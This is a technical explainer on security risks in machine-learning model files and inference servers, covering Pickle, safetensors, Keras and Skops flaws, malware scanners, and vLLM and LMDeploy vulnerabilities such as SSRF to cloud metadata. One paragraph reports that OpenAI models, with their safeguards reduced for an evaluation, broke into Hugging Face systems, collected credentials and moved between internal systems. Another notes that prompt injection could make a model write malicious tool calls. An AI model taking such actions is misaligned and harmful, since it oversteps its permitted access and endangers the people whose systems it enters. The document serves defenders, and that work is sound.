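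Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, had a fault that leaked data. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026), an attacker could upload a GGUF file that declared more data than it contained. While converting the model to a smaller size, Ollama read past the end of the data and copied whatever was there into the new model. This could include API keys, environment variables and other users' conversations. The attacker then had Ollama upload the new model to their own server. The attacker needed access to Ollama's upload address but didn't need to run any code to steal secrets.

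Ollama is written in Go, a language that normally prevents such reads. CERT/CC's *Ollama GGUF Quantization Remote Memory Leak* (2026), which appears to describe the same fault under another number, traces it to a Go feature that turns this protection off. CERT/CC couldn't reach the developers and reported that no patch existed, but MITRE's *CVE-2026-7482* lists 0.17.1 as the fixed version. That version checks each array's declared position and size against the file's length before reading.

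### How common Pickle is

Kellas and colleagues measured which model formats were used on Hugging Face at ten points over about two years, ending in March 2025. They counted only repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month, which grew from 2,296 at the first measurement to 16,661 at the last. At the last measurement, about 44.9% of these repositories contained at least one Pickle model. Repositories that offered only Pickle had more than 400 million downloads a month and included 29 of the 100 most downloaded models. More than 500 Pickle-only models came from Meta, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Intel, so people who download only from well-known publishers may still get Pickle files.

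Repositories that offered both Pickle and safetensors had another 1.7 billion monthly downloads. That number is a poor measure of exposure, because users may have loaded only the safetensors version. The 400 million figure is a better measure, since those users had no safer file to choose from, though some will have used a loader that restricts what Pickle can do. The group identified formats by file extension. Its last measurement, now more than a year and a half old, showed downloads of Pickle models still rising.

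### Malicious models, and models that a scanner flags

Almost all the malicious models that researchers have found on Hugging Face use Pickle, according to Kellas and colleagues. Some collect details about the victim's machine, some steal credentials, and others open a remote shell for the attacker. An earlier study cited by the group found that the rate of malicious uploads rose fivefold in a year, but the rate may have started from a very low level, so this doesn't show how likely a user is to encounter such a model. The group's own collection of 336 test models, 84 of them malicious, doesn't show this either, because the group chose the proportion and some of the malicious examples were synthetic.

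An attacker may not need Pickle or a software flaw. Pluto Security describes a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter, which the security company HiddenLayer exposed in May 2026. Visitors had to run a script, which installed a program that stole browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and the keys used to log in to other machines. The repository reached the top of Hugging Face's list of trending models, with about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours. Far fewer machines may have been infected, because downloading the files did no harm on its own and the total includes automated downloads.

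Attackers have also used data files this way. In July 2026, a malicious dataset ran code on one of Hugging Face's machines through two faults in the software that processes datasets. Zaban and Shani recount that the intruder then collected credentials and moved into several internal systems. OpenAI later said that the intruder was a group of its own models, whose safeguards it had reduced for an evaluation. Mascellino (2026) reports more than 17,000 logged events over a weekend in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*. Hugging Face found no sign that the intruder had changed any public models.

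Counts of dangerous models often include models that were flagged but not shown to be malicious. A scanner flags a Pickle file that names a function the scanner's rules treat as suspicious. Someone then has to establish what the function does in that file before calling the file malicious. Hugging Face's scanner flagged ner-english-fast, a model with over a million downloads that finds names in English text. Kellas and colleagues checked the file's instructions by hand, compared them with the source code of the library that had made the file, and concluded that the model was harmless. Few users could do this for every model they try.

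Researchers' demonstrations can also run code without permission. Pluto Security's test of the Transformers flaw did so to open a YouTube video. A scanner would be right to flag such a model, although its makers meant no harm. The number of flagged files therefore includes harmless models and demonstrations as well as attacks, and excludes malicious files that name only functions the scanner doesn't recognise as dangerous.

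## Safer file formats, restricted loaders and malware scanners

The simplest defence against a model file that runs code is a format that cannot contain executable code. People who need the older formats can restrict what the loader may call, or scan a file before they load it. All of these stop real attacks, but they depend on conditions that names such as "safe mode" and "weights only" tend to obscure.

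### The layout of a safetensors file

Hugging Face released safetensors in 2022 as a replacement for Pickle. According to Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors*, the first 8 bytes of a file give the length of a JSON header, which lists the name, number type, shape, and start and end positions of each of the model's tensors (arrays of numbers). The rest of the file contains the numbers themselves. Unlike Pickle, safetensors has no instruction that makes the loader call a function.

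The reader still has to check the header against the data. Hugging Face's *Metadata Parsing* shows a real entry from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. A tensor called `h.10.ln_1.weight` holds 768 numbers of type F32, which take 4 bytes each. It starts at byte 223,154,176 of the number section and ends at byte 223,157,248. The checks go as follows:

1. The shape and type imply a size of 768 × 4 = 3,072 bytes.
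2. The positions imply a size of 223,157,248 − 223,154,176 = 3,072 bytes, which matches.
3. The previous tensor must end where this one starts, and the next must start where this one ends.
4. The last tensor must end exactly where the file ends.

Because tensors can't overlap, loading a model should never take more memory than the size of its file. The library also rejects headers larger than 100 MB, so an attacker can't stall the parser with an enormous one.

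### The 2023 audit of safetensors

The first and last of these checks were faulty until an outside audit in 2023. Hugging Face commissioned it with the non-profit research group EleutherAI and the AI company Stability AI. Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues (2023) report the results for the security consultancy Trail of Bits in *EleutherAI, Hugging Face Safetensors Library Security Assessment*. Two consultants spent a week each examining a single version of the library and its Python interface.

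The size calculation in safetensors could overflow, as it did in the GGUF readers, so a tensor with an impossibly large shape could pass the first check. The danger was smaller because safetensors is written in Rust, which checks positions again when the program uses them, so the likely result was a crash.

The library also didn't check that the last tensor ended where the file did. An attacker could therefore append a second file to create a polyglot, a file that is valid in two formats. The consultants made a safetensors file that was also a Keras model, so two programs could load different models from it. They published their report as a PDF that also opens as a ZIP archive containing four example polyglots. Hugging Face fixed both faults.

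The audit produced ten findings, none of high severity, and Hugging Face resolved nine. It left the tenth, which concerned tensors of size zero, because PyTorch produces them. The consultants rated the library's memory safety as strong, but its arithmetic, data handling and documentation as weak. They also disliked the JSON header and would have preferred a new version of the format without JSON. If a header lists the same name twice, Hugging Face's library rejects the file, Python's built-in JSON reader keeps the second entry, and a popular reader for the Go language keeps the first. Two programs could then load different weights from the same file. Hugging Face now forbids duplicate names in its format description, but warns that other readers may not enforce this.

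EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* says that the audit found no critical flaw leading to code execution. That is fair for the code that reads safetensors files. However, the project also included a script for converting PyTorch models that loaded Pickle files without restrictions. Converting a malicious model could therefore run its code, even though the resulting safetensors file would be harmless. The auditors didn't know whether Hugging Face ran the script on its own servers, so they left the severity undetermined. The fix was to add a warning and a request for confirmation.

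### Where the model's code comes from

A safetensors file stores named tensors, such as the 768 numbers in `h.10.ln_1.weight`, but not the code that computes with them. That code has to come from a library such as Transformers or vLLM, or from the model's publisher. Safetensors removes most of the risk of loading a stranger's weights if the code comes from a library the user already trusts. If the publisher supplies the code, the user still runs a stranger's code, whatever format the weights are in.

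The Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* (2026) blurs this distinction by claiming that safetensors' move to the foundation, which also hosts PyTorch and vLLM, reduces the security risks of "model architectures and execution". The format contains no architecture, so it can't make one safer. Uni2TS and FlexTok, described earlier, both stored their weights in safetensors and still called whichever function a model's settings specified.

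An ONNX file includes the model's calculation, but builds it from a limited set of predefined operations. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, consider it unlikely that such a file could run arbitrary code. The scikit-learn documentation calls ONNX the most secure way to save that library's models, but many of them can't be converted, and the format is better suited to running a model than to training it further. Running the model would be enough for a hospital that only wants summaries.

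### PyTorch's `weights_only` setting

PyTorch's `weights_only` setting keeps the Pickle format but blocks most of what it can do. The loader accepts tensors, simple values such as numbers and text, and a short allowlist of PyTorch functions. As with safetensors, the user has to get the model's code separately. PyTorch added the setting in version 1.13 and turned it on by default in version 2.6.

In April 2025, OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) recorded that a malicious file loaded with PyTorch's `torch.load` could run an attacker's commands even with `weights_only=True` set. The flaw affected versions up to 2.5.1 and has a CVSS score of 9.3. OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6*, which carries the original report, notes that PyTorch's documentation treated the setting as safe. The flaw mattered most to careful users who had turned the setting on, because the old default gave no protection from malicious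 Pickle files. Version 2.6.0 fixed the flaw and turned the setting on by default.

A second flaw, in January 2026, could be exploited without calling a forbidden function. One of Pickle's instructions stores a value in a dictionary, Python's structure for pairing names with values. OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026) explains that the loader let a file apply this instruction to other kinds of object, which could corrupt memory. The loader also didn't check that the amount of data a file declared matched the amount it contained. An attacker might have been able to run code this way. The flaw has a score of 8.8, and version 2.10.0 fixed it.

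GCVE (2026) includes a CISA assessment from 30 January that lists no exploitation of this second flaw. The fix has spread slowly. Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* lists the PyTorch packages in two versions of the operating system as vulnerable. One package is based on PyTorch 2.6.0, so its users have the setting on by default but lack the latest fix. PyTorch's developers had already documented the setting's limitations in their security policy and file-loading instructions in October 2025, according to the change history of PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*.

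The allowlist also rejects many harmless models. Kellas and colleagues could examine 1,426 of the 1,500 most popular repositories that offered only Pickle models. In 219 of those they examined (15.4%), at least one model used a function that `weights_only` forbids. These 219 repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a month. Users can add functions to the allowlist, but they have to work out for themselves which ones are safe. Some libraries turn the setting off instead. The flair library does this to load its own models, including ner-english-fast, the harmless model that Hugging Face's scanner flagged.

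### PickleBall

Kellas and colleagues designed PickleBall to load more of these models safely. It analyses each library's source code to make an allowlist for that library. The reasoning is that a genuine model file needs only the functions that rebuild the kind of object the library expects, while an attacker's file needs other functions as well.

Suppose a library defines a class called Model, whose weights belong to another class, Tensor. PickleBall starts with Model. If Model has no `__reduce__` method, PickleBall permits the class and then examines its subclasses and the types of its attributes, which leads to Tensor. If Tensor has a `__reduce__` method that specifies a function for reading weights, PickleBall permits that function and examines the types of its arguments. It continues until it has no classes left to examine. Nothing in this chain leads to `os.system`, so loading a file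 that tries to call it causes an error.

PickleBall produces a list of what a file may import and a shorter list of what it may call. If a file imports something that isn't on the first list, PickleBall substitutes an inert object and raises an error only if the program tries to use it. This helps with models that contain leftover training details the user doesn't need.

The group tested PickleBall on 252 harmless models from 16 libraries and 84 malicious ones. PickleBall and `weights_only` both blocked all the malicious models, but PickleBall loaded 201 of the harmless ones (79.8%) and `weights_only` loaded 157 (62.3%). The whole improvement came from four libraries: flair, PyAnnote and two versions of the image recognition software YOLO. PickleBall loaded 46 of their 95 models, and `weights_only` loaded none. For the other 12 libraries, `weights_only` loaded all 157 models and PickleBall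 loaded 155. PickleBall is therefore most useful to people who need one of those four libraries, although about half of those libraries' models would still fail to load.

Some failures had simple causes, such as YOLO models referring to the same class by different names. Others occurred because Python is hard to analyse, since a program can add new attributes to an object while it runs. The group also had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand before its analysis tool could process them.

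PickleBall took a median of 14 seconds to analyse a library, and it only has to repeat the analysis when the library changes. Loading a model took 2.62% longer on average than with the version of Python's loader written in Python. The slowdown in ordinary use is probably larger, because the version written in C is faster.

The perfect result on malicious models is also less conclusive than it seems, because scanners had already identified 82 of the 84 and their creators had no reason to try to evade PickleBall. A determined attacker would have some options, because the lists of permitted imports and calls are much longer than the models need. The sentence_transformers models imported 5 classes and functions and called 2, while the policy let them import 1,087 and call 61. Kellas and colleagues know of no attack that combines permitted functions to do harm, but they don't rule one out. PickleBall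 also trusts the library's own code and doesn't examine the weights.

### Six flaws in Keras and Skops

Keras, a library for building neural networks, and Skops, which saves scikit-learn models, can each store an entire model, including its structure, in a single file. The file describes the structure in JSON and is supposed to be safe to load. In Keras, a setting called `safe_mode`, on by default, blocks Lambda layers that contain arbitrary Python code. Skops shows the user any types that aren't already trusted and loads the file only if the user approves them.

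Digregorio and colleagues examined the source code of both libraries by hand and found six flaws, all of which let a malicious file run code:

| Library and CVE | What went wrong | The fix |
|---|---|---|
| Keras, CVE-2025-1550 | A file could name almost any Python function as a layer of the model | An allowlist of trusted modules |
| Keras, CVE-2025-8747 and CVE-2025-9906 | A file could call Keras's own functions, including one that turned off `safe_mode` | A check on the type of object, and a denylist of risky functions |
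| Keras, CVE-2025-9905 | Keras ignored `safe_mode` for files in the older HDF5 format | `safe_mode` now covers HDF5 |
| Skops, CVE-2025-54413 | A chain of attribute lookups led from a trusted object to functions that run code | Skops checks each lookup and shows it to the user |
| Skops, CVE-2025-54412 | Skops checked one function name but called another | The name must match the function that Skops calls |
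| Skops, CVE-2025-54886 | When creating a model's description page, Skops loaded some files as Pickle without warning | The user must allow Pickle explicitly |

JSON can't run code, but these libraries used it to specify which Python objects to create and which functions to call. Safetensors also uses JSON, in its header, but its reader uses the header only to find arrays of numbers. The Keras flaws also show how hard it is to make an allowlist strict enough. After the first fix, a file could call only functions from trusted modules, most of them Keras's own, but some of those functions were dangerous.

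Google's security team, which handles reports about Keras, marked the HDF5 flaw as infeasible to fix. It told the researchers that it "won't treat Keras safe_mode as a security boundary", meaning that users shouldn't count on the setting to stop a determined attacker. The team added that it didn't speak for Keras's developers, who fixed the flaw in version 3.11.3. Google also issued a CVE identifier for the flaw. A user could reasonably have concluded from the name `safe_mode`, the documentation and the CVE record that the setting was a security boundary.

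Many users don't install fixes quickly. In the three weeks after Keras 3.9.0 fixed the first flaw, two versions from 2023 were the second and third most downloaded, at about 1.1 million and 900,000. Automated downloads may inflate these figures too.

### Malware scanners

A scanner can warn users about a file without changing how they load it. Most scanners work from a denylist of suspicious functions or behaviour. Kellas and colleagues tested two of them on their 336 models. ModelScan, which reads a file without running it, missed 9 of the 84 malicious models. Five of these used functions that weren't on its list, and three others loaded further harmful content at run time. ModelTracer, which loads the model and monitors its behaviour, missed 40. It checks for new programs, network connections and changes to file permissions, so it misses models that only read or overwrite files. Both scanners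 interfered less with normal work than PickleBall, which refused to load 51 of the 252 harmless models. ModelScan wrongly flagged 16 and ModelTracer none.

Scanners can also have bugs. The Hacker News' *Picklescan Bugs Allow Malicious PyTorch Models to Evade Scans and Execute Code* (2025) describes three critical flaws in Picklescan, a free scanner for Pickle files. JFrog, which sells a competing scanner, found them.

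Hugging Face was the only one of five model hubs that Digregorio and colleagues found to have documented scanning. It uses several scanners and shows the most severe result as the model's overall label. With the company's permission, the group uploaded files that exploited its six flaws, several weeks after the CVE records became public, along with other Keras models for comparison:

| Uploaded file | Protect AI's scanner | JFrog's scanner | Overall label |
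|---|---|---|---|
| Keras, function named as a layer | Unsafe | No issue | Unsafe |
| Keras, `safe_mode` turned off | Suspicious | Stuck in the queue | None |
| Keras HDF5, malicious Lambda layer | No result | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Skops, chain of lookups | No issue | Not a model | Safe |
| Skops, mismatched function name | No issue | Not a model | Safe |
| Skops, Pickle loaded without warning | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
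| Keras, harmless Lambda layer (both formats) | Suspicious | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Keras, malicious Lambda layer (newer format) | No issue | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Keras, no Lambda layer (both formats) | No issue | No issue | Safe |

Two other scanners, Picklescan and the general antivirus program ClamAV, raised no alarm about any of the files. Picklescan used the file extension to determine what to scan, so it flagged a malicious Pickle file named .pkl or .pt but skipped the same file when its name ended in .skops.

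The two Skops files marked "Safe" are the most worrying result. None of the scanners supported the Skops format, so "Safe" meant only that no scanner had reported a problem. A label such as "not scanned" would have been accurate. Hugging Face created Skops, which makes the gap harder to excuse. Combining the scanners helped in one case, when Protect AI flagged a Keras file that JFrog did not. But it also spread false alarms, because JFrog's mistaken verdict alone was enough to mark a harmless Lambda layer as unsafe.

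False alarms also inflate the published totals. Protect AI, which sells its scanner, reported in April 2025 finding 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. However, its rules flag some Keras models just for having a Lambda layer. Another study, which Digregorio and colleagues cite, monitored Hugging Face for three months and found 91 malicious models.

### How users understand the word "safe"

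Digregorio and colleagues also surveyed people who work with machine learning, without telling them that the study was about security. Of the 62 who answered, 53 had experience of loading or sharing models. They rated how comfortable they would be running short pieces of code that loaded someone else's model, on a scale from 1 to 10:

| Setting | Average comfort, off | Average comfort, on | Worried about code execution, off | Worried about code execution, on |
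|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keras `safe_mode` | 4.5 | 7.8 | 44 of 53 | 8 of 53 |
| PyTorch `weights_only` | 5.9 | 7.0 | 28 of 53 | 13 of 53 |

`safe_mode` blocks the easiest attack, so it is reasonable to feel more comfortable with it on, but only 8 participants still worried about code execution, and half of those were security specialists. The names of the settings may also have influenced participants. A file can run any code with either setting off, yet participants worried more about `safe_mode=False`, which reads like a warning, than about `weights_only=False`. This is only a plausible explanation, because the two questions also differed in other ways.

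Similarly, 39 of the 53 said that a hub with security scanners would make them more comfortable. The group recruited participants through social media and direct contact, so the percentages may not hold for the whole field. The difference between the two Keras answers is probably too large to be due to chance.

### Whether a safe format is enough

Supporters of safetensors want everyone to use a safe format by default. In the Linux Foundation's announcement, Matt White, the PyTorch Foundation's technology chief, credits safetensors with "halting risk associated with arbitrary code execution". Others say that models are code and that users should isolate them like any untrusted program. Google's security team described models as code to Digregorio and colleagues, and HiddenLayer, which sells AI security products, also describes them that way. Under PyTorch's security policy, *SECURITY.md*,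 running an untrusted model is equivalent to running untrusted code.

The conflicting conclusions are partly about different file formats. Digregorio and colleagues conclude that a file format can't guarantee safe loading, but they attacked formats that restore a whole model and left safetensors for future work. Their results show that replacing Pickle with JSON isn't enough if the JSON can still specify which functions to call, but they don't show that safetensors fails. Safetensors is safer because it can express so little, but for the same reason it can't replace Pickle for every model.

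The supporters of safetensors have the better argument for standard models whose code is already in a trusted library. If the hospital chooses such a model, it can load the weights from safetensors and refuse custom code. An attacker would then need to exploit a bug in the library or the file reader, which is much harder than making a malicious Pickle file. For a research group that tries new models with their publishers' code, the weight format makes little difference, and isolation is the main protection.

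Isolation is useful even with safer file formats, since a GGUF file can exploit a memory error without containing any code. Someone who needs a model that exists only in Pickle can convert it once on an isolated machine with no credentials, then load the safetensors version everywhere else. Neither isolation nor a safer format detects a model that an attacker has trained to give wrong answers, because its weights are ordinary numbers in a valid file.

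### Signed models

A digital signature shows who published a file. The publisher calculates a short fingerprint of the model's files and signs it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed the files and that they haven't changed since. In a 2025 position paper cited by Digregorio and colleagues, Meiklejohn and colleagues propose using cryptography to protect the supply of models.

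A malicious model can have a valid signature. An attacker can sign it with their own key, so a user who doesn't know whose key to expect learns little from checking the signature. An honest publisher can also unknowingly sign a file that someone has already tampered with. The signature needs to cover everything the loader reads, because an attacker who can't change the weights may still be able to put a dangerous setting in the configuration file.

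Signing would help the hospital most with the adapted model that its build system uploads to the hub. The build system could sign each version, and the inference server could refuse to load any version without a valid signature. A thief with the hub token could still replace the files, but the server would reject the replacements. This protection fails if the thief also gets the signing key, so the hospital shouldn't store the key with the token.

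## Images, links and prompts sent to the server, and how to check them

Even with a trustworthy model, the hospital's inference server receives untrusted input with every request. Inference servers have had serious flaws in how they handle media files, links, embeddings and the model's own answers.

### A flaw in video decoding

vLLM passes video files to OpenCV, which decodes them with a bundled copy of FFmpeg, a media library written in C. An attacker could take over the server by combining a fault in this decoder with a leak elsewhere in vLLM. The pair has the identifier CVE-2026-22778 and a CVSS score of 9.8, and GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) dates the advisory to 2 February.

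When Pillow, a Python image library, can't read an image, its error message includes the memory address of the object that held the data. vLLM sent this message back to the caller, although address randomisation is supposed to keep such addresses secret. vLLM's advisory, reproduced in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-565* (2026), estimates that the leak left an attacker about 8 possible positions to guess among, down from about 4 billion.

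The decoder fault affected videos made of JPEG 2000 images. The decoder stores brightness and colour in separate areas of memory. For an image W pixels wide and H high, brightness takes W × H bytes. Colour is stored at half the width and half the height, so each colour area holds only a quarter as much. The format lets a file reassign these channels. If a file assigned brightness to a colour channel, the decoder wrote all W × H bytes into the smaller area and overran it by three quarters of that amount. For a 150 by 64 pixel image, it wrote 9,600 bytes into a space for 2,400, and the other 7,200 overwrote neighbouring memory.

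The flaw affected only servers whose model accepts video. The hospital sends only pages, but its server would probably still be affected if it ran Qwen3-VL, which accepts video as well as images. Setting an API key didn't prevent the attack, because vLLM's `/invocations` endpoint accepts the same requests without a key. Version 0.14.1 fixed the flaw. MITRE's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) lists no known exploitation as of 3 February, but that was only a day after publication.

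### From an image link to cloud credentials

LMDeploy, an inference server from Shanghai AI Laboratory, had an SSRF flaw in the code that fetches images. Before version 0.12.3, an attack on a rented cloud machine could go as follows:

1. The attacker sends a chat request that includes an image link. The link leads to `169.254.169.254`, the address of the cloud's metadata service, and asks for credentials.
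2. LMDeploy's `load_image` function fetches any link that starts with "http", without checking where it leads.
3. The metadata service answers because the request comes from the machine it serves. The answer can include temporary credentials for whatever the owner has allowed that machine to do.
4. LMDeploy treats the answer as an image. If the text gets back to the attacker, for example in the model's reply, they can use the credentials until they expire.

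AWS's *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities* explains that the EC2 Instance Metadata Service exists so that customers don't have to store long-lived credentials on each machine. Only software on the machine can reach the service, which is good protection unless an outsider can choose what that software fetches.

The last step is the least certain because credentials are text, which an image decoder should reject. LMDeploy's advisory, *PYSEC-2026-2607* (OSV, 2026), lists credential theft as the outcome, but its test shows only that the function requests any address it is given. Even a failed download can help an attacker, because the error may reveal that a database is listening at that address. The advisory also notes that LMDeploy accepted connections from any network by default and didn't require an API key.

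Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) describes an attack on a honeypot, a decoy server that the company had set up after the flaw became public. The attack came 12 hours and 31 minutes after the advisory appeared in GitHub's main database. LMDeploy's own page had carried the advisory for three days before that, so the attacker may have had about three and a half days to prepare. The attacker made ten requests in about eight and a half minutes, first trying the metadata service, then looking for databases and other internal services and testing whether the server could contact an outside address. Sysdig found no public exploit code from before the attack and concludes that the advisory contained enough detail to write an exploit. Sysdig sells tools that detect such attacks, and one session on a decoy doesn't show how many real servers lost credentials.

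Amazon's newer metadata service, IMDSv2, would have blocked the first of those requests. A program must get a session token with a PUT request, a type normally used to send data, and include that token when requesting credentials. An image loader sends only GET requests, the type that fetches a page, so it can't get the token. By default, the reply containing the token can't travel beyond the first network device, which can keep it from reaching a container. Sysdig considers requiring IMDSv2 the single most worthwhile defence against this kind of flaw.

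AWS introduced IMDSv2 in 2019 and warns that customers get its full benefit only after turning off the old version. InfoQ (2023) reported that new types of Amazon machine would support only IMDSv2 unless the customer turned the old version back on. IMDSv2 does not protect other internal services, such as the hospital's laboratory system, which would answer an ordinary GET request.

### Prompt embeddings

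Some applications convert text to embeddings (arrays of numbers) themselves and send them to the server instead of a prompt. vLLM accepted these embeddings as serialized PyTorch tensors and loaded them with `weights_only` on, so the data couldn't call forbidden functions. The data could still corrupt memory through a flaw that GitLab's *CVE-2025-62164* (2025) dates to November 2025.

The problem was with sparse tensors, which save space by listing only the nonzero values, their positions and the overall shape. If a tensor's declared shape has 4 rows but it lists a value in row 1,000, a program expanding it to a full array sets aside memory for 4 rows and then writes the value far outside them. PyTorch can check the positions first, but this check is off by default because it takes time. According to vLLM's advisory (*PYSEC-2026-2018* in OSV), a bad tensor could crash the server and might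 let an attacker run code.

Closing the gap took several attempts. Version 0.11.1 only turned prompt embeddings off by default, so operators who needed them were still exposed, according to OSV's *GHSA-mcmc-2m55-j8jj* (2026). vLLM later turned on PyTorch's check whenever it loaded an embedding. But PyTorch has a single setting for this check across the whole process, so if a request contained two embeddings, vLLM could finish loading one and turn the check off while still loading the other. NVD's *CVE-2026-73557* (2026) lists version 0.26.0 as the fix for this flaw.

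### Model output that the server ran as code

A language model can use an outside function by writing a tool call, which names the function and gives its arguments. The server must convert each argument from text into a value, such as a number or a list. In August 2025, vLLM's developers disclosed that their parser for the model Qwen3-Coder sometimes did this with Python's `eval` function, which runs text as code. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2014* (2026) gives three conditions: the operator had turned on tool calls, the operator had chosen this parser, and the argument had no type that the parser recognised. The hospital's server would have met none of them, since it only writes summaries.

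Red Hat's *CVE-2025-9141* rates the flaw as important but not critical, because the attacker needs valid login credentials. That is reasonable if only users write prompts. If the model also reads documents from strangers, a stranger could use prompt injection to try to make it write a malicious tool call. The request would then reach the server under an honest user's login. The injection might fail, but the parser shouldn't depend on that. Python has a safer function that accepts only plain values and doesn't run any code.

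Some applications deliberately run code that a model generates. vLLM includes an optional demonstration tool that runs such code in a container, but the vLLM project warns that by default the container may be able to reach internal services and the cloud metadata address. Checking the code can't reliably make it safe, so the operator has to limit what the container can reach.

### Validation, sanitising and authentication

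Input validation means checking that data has the properties a program needs, and rejecting it if it doesn't. Sanitising means changing data to remove something harmful before using it. Authentication establishes who sent a request. A doctor can log in correctly and still forward a malicious attachment, so authentication doesn't replace checking the content.

vLLM's developers used sanitising to stop the leak of memory addresses. They wrote a function that removes addresses from error messages, but it had to run everywhere that the server sends one. Six days after introducing it, they added a new set of request addresses without it. The researcher Kai Aizen found five places in the code of May 2026 where errors still went out unchanged, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3408* (2026). The function also recognised addresses in only one exact notation. A fixed message such as "unreadable image"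 would have left nothing to remove.

### Limits on size

A size limit has to cover both what arrives and what it turns into, because compressed data can expand enormously. vLLM's guide describes sparse embeddings of a few hundred bytes that would grow to hundreds of gigabytes. Its current default limits are:

| Input | Limit on what arrives | Limit after decoding |
|---|---|---|
| File from a link | 256 MB | Depends on the type |
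| Image | None of its own | About 179 million pixels |
| Audio | 25 MB | 600 seconds and 256 MiB |
| Embedding | None of its own | 2 GiB |

These limits suit a server with many uses. An A4 page scanned at 200 dots per inch has about 3.9 million pixels, so the hospital could set a much lower image limit without affecting its work.

A server also has to enforce limits before it does resource-intensive work, and on every route that leads to that work. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Vllm package* lists several failures in vLLM. For speech recognition, vLLM enforced its 25 MB limit only after reading the whole upload into memory. Its limit on audio length covered speech recognition but not chat, where a file of a few kilobytes could expand to several gigabytes. Users could also set the number of video frames to process in their requests. On a server running Qwen2-VL or Qwen3-VL, 74 extra bytes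 in the request raised peak memory use from 2,271 to 13,629 MiB.

### Allowlisted formats and strict schemas

Every format a server accepts exposes a decoder to untrusted input, so an allowlist should contain only the formats the application uses. The server has to check the file's content, since the sender chooses the filename. For video, it also has to check the encoding inside the container, because MOV files can hold images in many encodings, including the JPEG 2000 images used in the vLLM attack. Allowing all MOV files exposes the decoders for all of those encodings.

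A schema does the same for the request itself by listing the permitted fields and the type and range of each. A strict schema also rejects any field that isn't on the list. Developers often let the gateway ignore unknown fields, but the server behind it may act on them. For example, vLLM's `n` field sets the number of answers to generate for one prompt, and without a limit, a single request could exhaust the server's memory. vLLM now allows up to 16,384 answers, and the suggested limit for public services is 64 or 128, but the hospital needs only one answer per prompt.

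Text needs checking too, because vLLM 0.10.0 could crash if a prompt contained the text of the marker that stands for an image but no actual image. A schema that accepts any text would let such a prompt through. The hospital sends letters as page images, so a letter's author couldn't easily exploit the flaw, but an application that copies emails into prompts would have been exposed.

### Redrawing images

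A program can decode an image and save only the pixels as a new file. This removes hidden data, unusual features and anything appended to the original. The program that opens the original needs to run in its own process with little access to anything else, as in Chromium's normalization.

If the hospital redraws each page upright on a white background, staff can also review exactly what the model receives. Photographs often contain a rotation setting, and PNG files can have transparent areas. GitLab's list includes a vLLM flaw in which the server ignored the rotation setting and could reveal overlays that were almost invisible to a person.

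### Checking where a link leads

To check a link safely, the server has to look up the IP address for the website's name, refuse it if it isn't on the public internet, and then connect to that same address. LMDeploy's advisory suggested code for only the first two steps. The download library would look up the name again when connecting, and an attacker who controls the name could return a different address the second time.

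The program also has to repeat the check for each redirect, an instruction from a website to fetch a different address. LMDeploy didn't do this even after its maintainers fixed the original flaw, so an attacker could submit a public link that passed the check and then redirect the server to the metadata service. OX Security's *CVE-2026-63764* reports that George Chen told the maintainers on 12 June 2026 and, having received no reply, published the problem 36 days later. The maintainers added a fix two days after that, but no release included it when OX Security wrote its article.

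OX Security, which sells security software, quotes a score of 9.2 for the flaw, while VulnCheck gives 7.7. VulnCheck's score describes the flaw better because it includes the loss of confidential data. The 9.2 score leaves this out, even though stolen credentials are the main danger.

Operators who know which websites their images come from can allow links only to those sites. vLLM has a setting for this, and another that stops it from following redirects. The hospital can refuse all links at the inference server, because the letter application can put the page images directly in the request.

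### One letter, check by check

Suppose another clinic sends the hospital a link to a scanned letter. The letter application downloads the scan and asks the inference server for a summary. The hospital could make these checks, in this order:

| Check | What happens to the letter | Flaw it would have stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Address | The application accepts links only to the clinic's server, and checks the numerical address at the start and after every redirect | LMDeploy's SSRF flaw and the later redirect flaw |
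| Size | It stops the download at 20 MB and refuses pages over 10 million pixels | Attacks that exhaust memory, but none of the four main flaws |
| Format | It accepts only PNG and JPEG, judged by content | vLLM's video flaw |
| Redrawing | An isolated process returns raw pixels, and the application saves them as a new PNG | None, but it limits the damage from a fault in the PNG or JPEG decoder |
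| Schema | The gateway accepts one prompt and a few embedded PNG pages, and refuses links, video, embeddings and tool calls | The embedding flaw and the tool-call flaw |
| Output | The application reads the summary as text in fixed fields and never runs it | The same mistake as the tool-call flaw, if the application's developers had made it |

For a page of 1,654 by 2,339 pixels, the isolated process should return exactly 11,606,118 bytes, three for each pixel. The letter application can check this with one multiplication, which is much easier than validating a JPEG file.

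The clinic can choose the link and the scan, but it can't add a video or an embedding because the letter application writes the request to the server. Someone with access to the hospital's network might send their own requests. The gateway's schema would block requests that exploit any of the four flaws, since the hospital needs none of the features involved. This works only if nobody can bypass the gateway and contact the inference server directly. A public service that offers video and tool calls has to accept both, so it depends much more on the other checks and on fixing its decoders.

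### Checks that misread the input

A validator has to parse the input it checks, so it can have its own parsing bugs or interpret the input differently from the program it protects. vLLM's website allowlist failed twice because of such a difference in interpretation.

vLLM's developers added the list of permitted websites after a 2025 report that vLLM would fetch links to internal addresses. In January 2026, they disclosed that the check and the download used different Python libraries to read a link. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2020* (2026) explains that the two libraries follow different standards and disagree about backslashes. An attacker could write a link that seemed to lead to a permitted website when vLLM checked it but led elsewhere when vLLM fetched it.

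Version 0.14.1 made the check use the same library as the download. But vLLM had a second download function, which used a third library that also treated backslashes differently. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3411* (2026) lists 0.17.0 as the version that fixed this. GitLab's list also includes a loader for the MiMo-V2-Omni model that fetched links without using the check.

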